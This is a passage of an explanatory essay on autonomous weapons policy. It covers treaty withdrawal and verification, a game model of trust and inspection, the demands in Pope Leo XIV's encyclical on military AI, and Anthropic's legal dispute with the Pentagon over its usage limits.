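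Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. They still trusted the other members, but they feared an attack by Russia, which had never signed, and they had watched Russian minefields halt Ukraine's offensive in 2023. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty doesn't allow a country to leave during a war.

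This fits the third reading best. An agreement can begin with willing states and work for 25 years, and some members may still leave out of fear. However, about 160 states remain in the treaty, including many with dangerous neighbours. The five that left did not lack conscience, since their ministers mostly said they regretted the decision. Because the Finns feared Russia, better education in Helsinki about the suffering that mines cause would not have changed Finland's decision.

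An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia and the United States would face this problem from the start. Poland might sign it, then withdraw as soon as Russian drones began choosing their own targets.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty, because it would forbid a way of making decisions, which inspectors could not see from the outside of a drone. INF inspectors looked for missiles that were several metres long and came from a handful of factories. A missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, and other countries can watch its test flights.

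Suppose an inspector examines two quadcopters with the same camera, processor and explosive. One sends video to a pilot, who picks a target for the software to track. The other compares everyone it sees with a profile and attacks whoever matches. The inspector would need the code to tell them apart, but armies guard it closely because an enemy who reads it can learn how to fool the drone. Even inspecting the code would prove little about what the drone will run a week later, since a technician can load a different version in minutes. Ukraine and Russia each build drones by the million, so inspectors could examine only a tiny sample.

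In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking how armies use weapons instead of what the weapons can do. Armies would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw, what the operator ordered and who was accountable. They would immediately give an international body a short code computed from the record. If another state later accused an army of letting a machine decide, the army would have to produce the record. Anyone could then recompute the code, and it would not match if someone had altered even one frame of the video.

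This would keep tactics secret and make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards. An army could still leave an attack out of the system or create a false record at the time. The record would also show only that an operator approved the attack, not whether they had seriously considered it, though recording how long they took and what else they consulted would help.

States could also limit what is visible, such as how many drones one operator may launch at a time, or ban small explosive drones built without any link to an operator. Such rules are easier to check but cruder, because they would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. In wartime, captured drones also provide evidence, as when Ukrainian intelligence examined parts of the Russian V2U. But the accuser is usually at war with the accused, so neutral laboratories would have to repeat the examination.

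The Holy See's diplomats first proposed an international organisation to oversee the development of AI systems in 2021, and repeated the proposal in November. The obvious model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a store because the material is scarce and hard to move unnoticed. Software is plentiful and easy to move secretly, so an AI agency might do better at setting standards, holding the sealed records and investigating accusations than at searching for hidden weapons.

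Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement that set rules for warships and aircraft meeting at sea. Two rival navies could agree how their unmanned vessels signal to each other and keep their distance. This would need hardly any inspection, because each navy would follow the rules to avoid collisions. Such an agreement would address the escalation that the Holy See fears, but not its objection to machines that kill people.

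### Trust and inspection in a simple game

A game with invented numbers shows how trust and inspection work together. Two rival governments each decide whether to refrain or to deploy weapons that choose human targets. The table gives one government's results, with higher numbers being better.

| | The rival refrains | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **The government refrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The government deploys** | 3 | 2 |

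Both governments do best if both refrain, but one that refrains alone gets the worst result, so each government's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Let *p* be the chance that the rival refrains. On average, refraining is then worth 4*p*, and deploying is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Refraining is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3.

A government that puts the chance at 60% will therefore deploy, even though it would rather live in a world without these weapons. Its rival may reason the same way, and then both end up with 2 instead of 4, though neither is wicked. This is the situation John describes, and more trust would solve it.

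Now suppose inspectors are likely to catch a government that deploys in secret, so that deploying alone is worth only 2. Deploying then gives 2 whatever the rival does, and refraining is better if 4*p* is greater than 2, so the threshold falls to 1/2. The government that was 60% confident now refrains because it needs less trust, even though it trusts its rival no more than before. The INF Treaty worked partly in this way.

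The result changes if deploying alone is worth 5, perhaps because a surprise attack by autonomous drones could win a war. Deploying is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Refraining would be the better choice only if *p* were above 2, and a probability can't exceed 1, so no degree of trust is enough. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by deploying, since it gets 5 instead of 4.

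Trust and inspection can partly replace each other as long as deploying alone is worth less than mutual restraint, which is worth 4 in this game. Once deploying alone is worth more than that, trust has no effect until something lowers the payoff. Inspection could lower it from 5 to 3, and trust would then matter again. This is difficult when software can be hidden, because inspection barely reduces the expected payoff of cheating if it is unlikely to catch the cheat.

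Conscience could also reduce the temptation. The numbers stand for everything a government cares about, so leaders who were horrified at letting machines hunt people would value a victory won that way at less than 5. A change of heart can therefore work either by reducing people's fear, so that they think the rival is more likely to show restraint, or by stirring their conscience, so that they want the forbidden weapon less. Paragraph 113 is mainly about fear. Leo's peace message adds conscience, which is the more useful of the two in the hardest version of the game.

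The change of heart has to happen on both sides, though. If conscience leads one government to lower the value it places on deploying alone to 3, while its rival's stays at 5, the rival will deploy whatever the first does. The first government then gets 0 if it refrains and 2 if it deploys, so refraining is still unsafe despite its change of heart. A Finnish or Ukrainian minister is in roughly this position.

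Such a government gains more from protection. If good defences raise the value of refraining alone from 0 to 1 in the original game, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it does with inspection. Interceptors that shoot down drones without targeting people could therefore make a treaty easier to keep.

Real governments face several rivals and choose again every year. More rivals make restraint harder. If one cheat is enough to spoil the agreement, and each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all five refrain is about 59%. Repeated choices make restraint easier, because a government that cheats can expect others to deploy in response. That threat works only if the others find out about the cheating, so it depends on verification too.

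Russia and the United States may refuse binding rules because they expect others to cheat or because they expect to win a race, and the votes in Geneva don't show which. John's remedy fits the first motive much better than the second. Offering mutual inspection would be one way to tell the motives apart, since a government that is mainly afraid gains from seeing what its rival has, even if it has to show its own weapons in return.

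## What would integral disarmament change in how AI weapons are built and used?

Integral disarmament would make AI targeting slower, because armies would have to give officers more time for each decision and keep a record of how they reached it. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* turns the idea into demands, mostly in paragraphs 199 and 200. Six months after he published it, no army, company or Catholic investor is known to have changed its practice because of these demands. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the best-known refusal by an AI company, began before the encyclical and has not changed American policy.

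### What Leo asks for, and what anyone could check

In paragraph 199, Leo gives three criteria for using AI in war: people must be able to identify who is responsible, whoever decides must have time for a moral judgement, and armed forces must protect civilians. Paragraph 200, which the USCCB summarises, adds three requirements: a clear chain of responsibility must lead to a person, lethal force must stay under human control, and the world must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race. Human Rights Watch quotes the second requirement, under which nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes".

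| Demand | What an outsider could check | What Leo leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Personal responsibility (199) and traceable decisions (200) | Whether each strike has a named officer and a full record | How far up the chain the responsibility goes |
| Time for moral judgement (199) | Time spent on each target | The minimum |
| Protection of civilians (199) | Error rates, deaths, damage to water and power supplies | How much harm is too much |
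| Human control of lethal force (200) | How many wrong proposals officers reject | What counts as effective |
| Shared international framework (200) | Whether states have agreed one | Nearly all of its contents |

Traceability is the most precise of these demands, since a strike either has a complete record or doesn't. The demand for time would be as precise if an army or a treaty set a number of minutes.

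An army could test whether its officers have real control over AI weapons. Airports occasionally show X-ray screeners fake images of weapons to measure how many the screeners miss. An army could similarly add false targets to the list an officer reviews, while blocking any real attack on them. An officer who approves nearly all the false targets has only nominal control.

Two of Leo's terms would be hard to test. He wants human control to be "self-aware", which presumably means that officers realise they are deciding to kill someone, and nobody could verify that from a log. If "opaque" covers any system whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, a ban on opaque systems would rule out most modern AI, including software that only recognises a tank. Leo more likely means a process that the officer cannot question or check, and a treaty would need to define the word that way.

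### Eighty targets an hour

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 80 targets an hour to one officer, who has 45 seconds to review each. If the system misidentifies 10% of them and the officer approves them all, eight strikes an hour are against the wrong target, or 96 in a twelve-hour shift. These numbers are invented, but they aren't far from what Israeli officers told *+972* about Lavender.

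Traceability would slow the officer down the least. If the officer takes another 15 seconds to record what they looked at and why they approved it, each target takes a minute and the total falls to 60 an hour. Six of those strikes would still be wrong, but the record would let an investigator see afterwards that the officer had no real chance to notice the mistake.

That matters for fairness as well as for learning. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people get blamed when automated systems they barely control go wrong. If personal responsibility means only a name on a form, the officer with 45 seconds takes the blame. Responsibility must also extend to the commander who set the pace and whoever accepted a 10% error rate.

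Allowing time for moral judgement would slow the review of targets much more. An officer may need less than a minute to judge a tank in an empty field, and an hour to judge a flat in a tower block. If the average is ten minutes, enough to look at recent images, ask a colleague and think about who else is in the building, one officer can review six targets an hour. If the extra time lets the officer catch three-quarters of the software's mistakes, about one wrong strike gets through every seven hours.

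| Arrangement | Officers | Targets reviewed per hour | Wrong strikes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds each, all approved | 1 | 80 | 8 |
| 1 minute each with a record, all approved | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| 10 minutes each, three-quarters of mistakes caught | 1 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 10 minutes each, three-quarters of mistakes caught | 14 | 80 | 2 |

Most of the improvement in the third row comes from attacking less. The slower pace cuts wrong proposals from 8 an hour to 0.6 before the officer rejects any. An army could meet the demand for time and keep its original pace by assigning 14 officers, as in the last row, but it would still hit the wrong target twice an hour.

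So protecting civilians has to be a separate demand. It would require the army to improve the software, or to stop using it where it makes too many mistakes. The army could also spend more time checking the proposals that put civilians most at risk. If 60 of the 80 proposals are military vehicles in open country and 20 are buildings in towns, one officer could check the vehicles in 45 minutes while four others spend ten minutes on each building. That takes five officers instead of fourteen, but it relies on the software to tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

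More time helps only if the officer has something to check the target against. At Minab, another hour with the outdated database entry would probably have revealed nothing, but a recent satellite photograph might have shown the football pitch within a minute.

An army that followed Leo's criteria would sometimes let a rocket launcher escape, because a launcher can drive away less than ten minutes after firing. The launcher could hit a city again the next day, and people the army was defending might die as a result. Delay usually does less harm when the target is fixed, such as a warehouse, because it will still be there hours later. Armies could therefore accept most of the delay without losing much, although they would have to admit that many targets they treat as urgent are not.

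### Who would have to act?

Commanders could start without a treaty. They decide how many officers review a list of proposed targets, how long those officers get, and whether anyone asks why an officer rejected so few. They also decide whether to praise staff for the number of targets they produce.

Leo addresses developers in paragraphs 111 and 209. Developers make choices that officers rarely see, such as the confidence level the software must reach before it puts someone on a list. A developer could keep the approval button locked until the officer has opened the evidence, show evidence against the proposal alongside the evidence for it, and display the date when someone last checked the site. After Minab, Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data. That may be right under its contract, but by Leo's first criterion the answer is inadequate unless somebody else had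 clearly accepted that responsibility.

Investors can exclude companies, though this is a less precise tool. The American bishops' investment guidelines already exclude makers of biological and chemical weapons, and a Catholic fund could add companies that sell weapons designed to choose human targets. Targeting software is harder to exclude because the same cloud company may serve an army, a hospital and the fund's own office. Shareholders could instead ask such a company to publish the conditions it attaches to military sales, though this won't achieve much if the buyer is free to ignore them.

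Legislators could make the criteria binding. In the United States, the rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the next defense secretary can rewrite. Congress could put a minimum standard of review into law and require the Pentagon to report how often officers reject a proposed target. Legislation would also be the most direct way to limit AI contracts that allow "any lawful use", because those contracts would not cover a use that Congress had banned.

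Believers who work for armies and technology companies face the demand personally. Under paragraph 2313 of the Catechism, blind obedience does not excuse people who carry out crimes against the law of nations. Most believers in these jobs will never get such a plainly criminal order. An engineer is more likely to wonder whether to improve a camera that may end up on an autonomous drone.

Catholic moral theologians judge such cases by how a person cooperates in the wrongdoing. Someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose is always at fault. Someone who contributes without sharing that purpose may be justified if the contribution is remote and the reason serious. The camera engineer's contribution is fairly remote, but that of a colleague who writes the code that picks out people is not. Soldiers have less freedom than either, since American law recognises conscientious objectors only if they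 object to all war. A soldier who objects only to autonomous weapons would have to ask for another post, or refuse and face the consequences.

### The wider demand of paragraph 110

In paragraph 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo extends disarmament from weapons to AI itself, which he wants to free from competition for dominance. So the demand covers companies racing to control a market and states racing to lead in the technology, even when neither is building a weapon. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) takes this to mean stricter national and international regulation of AI companies, and a say for ordinary people in how the technology develops. Leo knew that disarmament was a strong word, and said when he presented the encyclical that the present moment needs words capable of "awakening consciences", as Pontifical Mission Societies'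 *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* reports.

The breadth of the pope's call is a problem for anyone who wants results, because nobody could verify that AI had been freed from competition in the way a state can prove it has destroyed its last landmine. Commercial rivalry also makes useful software cheaper, and two firms competing to sell the better translation program don't threaten anyone's life. A government could praise the disarming of AI in general while continuing to buy drones that hunt people. Campaigners for a narrow ban may reasonably wish the pope had called only for that.

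The argument for the wider demand is that the military and commercial races are connected. Decode39's *Leo XIV warns against AI-driven warfare* argues that the encyclical links faster technology, private control of strategic power and the weakening of multilateral rules. Companies now sell armies versions of the general-purpose models they sell to everyone else. They need enormous revenue to pay for the next model, and a rival will usually take a contract they turn down. If so, one company's scruples will not limit military AI for long, and limiting it also requires dealing with the commercial race. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this.

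### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, which American intelligence and defence agencies have used since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

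In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, so a promise to obey existing law was not enough.

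Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. By an account that neither side disputes, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to serve the Pentagon without restrictions.

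Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the four-page case against Anthropic, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

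### The government's argument

The government's main argument is that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officers under them should choose how to fight because they answer to voters and courts, while a software company answers to its owners. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon and "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

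Michael also stated that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He worried that a commander under fire couldn't wait for a company to answer. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says the company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is the most persuasive version of the government's case, because it leaves a developer free to refuse altogether and objects only to selling with conditions.

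But armies often buy things with conditions, and the Pentagon had accepted these for more than a year. It could also have ended the contract and switched to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with. Thayer's argument explains why the Pentagon might want to switch, but not why it told unrelated contractors to cut ties with Anthropic.

Fourteen Catholic scholars supported Anthropic in a brief to the appeals court in March, two months before the encyclical. They argue that a just act of war needs a particular human judgement about proportionate force and the safety of civilians (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They oppose mass surveillance because it invades relationships that the Church considers sacred and moves power from local communities to a distant authority. They are stricter than Anthropic about weapons because they object on principle. Anthropic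 objected because today's models aren't reliable enough, so it could drop its limit once they are.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. Judge Lin ruled on one of them, in California, on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's only remaining argument was that officials could no longer trust the company, largely because it had criticised them in public.

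Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. She ruled against the president's ban, the order to contractors, and the designation under the older of the two laws.

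The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation during the war with Iran, weighing the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

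The rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but they are hard to reconcile. Lin examined what officials had said and done, and decided that the security risk wasn't their real reason. The majority in Washington left it to the defense secretary to weigh a new technology's risks. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it agrees, the Pentagon may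 keep Claude out of its supply chain.

### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its product out of uses it objected to, and told the court that this could cost it billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. It also made public an argument that officials and companies would otherwise have settled in private. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former military leaders.

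It did not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same uses elsewhere. Hegseth's remark about other vendors proved accurate within the week. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would leave the "any lawful use" policy in place. A company that insists on limits alone is like the government in the treaty game that shows restraint while its rival deploys. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel a developer. But a few companies would still have been deciding how a country fights, which is a good reason to prefer a law.

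The two limits would also not have helped the officer with 45 seconds per target. A system that proposes 80 targets an hour doesn't count as autonomous warfare as long as a person approves each strike. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude or the risk scores that a monitoring program records, so it would not have known if someone had broken these contractual limits. Leo's demand for traceable decisions requires more than a contract. Someone outside the unit that fires has to be able to read the record, and an inspector general or a parliamentary committee would be better suited to this than the supplier.

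### Has anyone changed because of the encyclical?

Anthropic is the company most visibly connected with *Magnifica Humanitas*. Its co-founder Christopher Olah spoke when Leo presented the encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May 2026. According to USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, Olah acknowledged that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence developers, and asked for informed critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing". This frank admission fits paragraph 110 well. But he announced no new limit, and the company had set its two existing limits long before.

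Some religious investors were willing to take sides over military AI before Leo's encyclical appeared. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition that includes many Catholic religious orders, joined a brief supporting Anthropic a month earlier, in April. The brief is therefore not evidence that Leo persuaded them, and no Catholic fund is known to have sold its shares in a maker of targeting software since the encyclical.

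Armed forces have shown even less sign of responding. Hegseth's instructions on AI contracts still stand, and in November the United States and Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, as they had before the encyclical.

Six months is a short time for an institution that signs contracts lasting years, and this kind of influence can be slow and hard to trace. The Arms Control Association notes that the Church has been bringing AI executives and religious leaders together for more than a decade at the Minerva Dialogues. Those meetings may have contributed to some of the industry's caution, though nobody has shown that they did. The evidence would be clearer if an army published how long its officers spend on each target, or if a developer wrote a minimum review time into a military contract and cited the encyclical as a reason.
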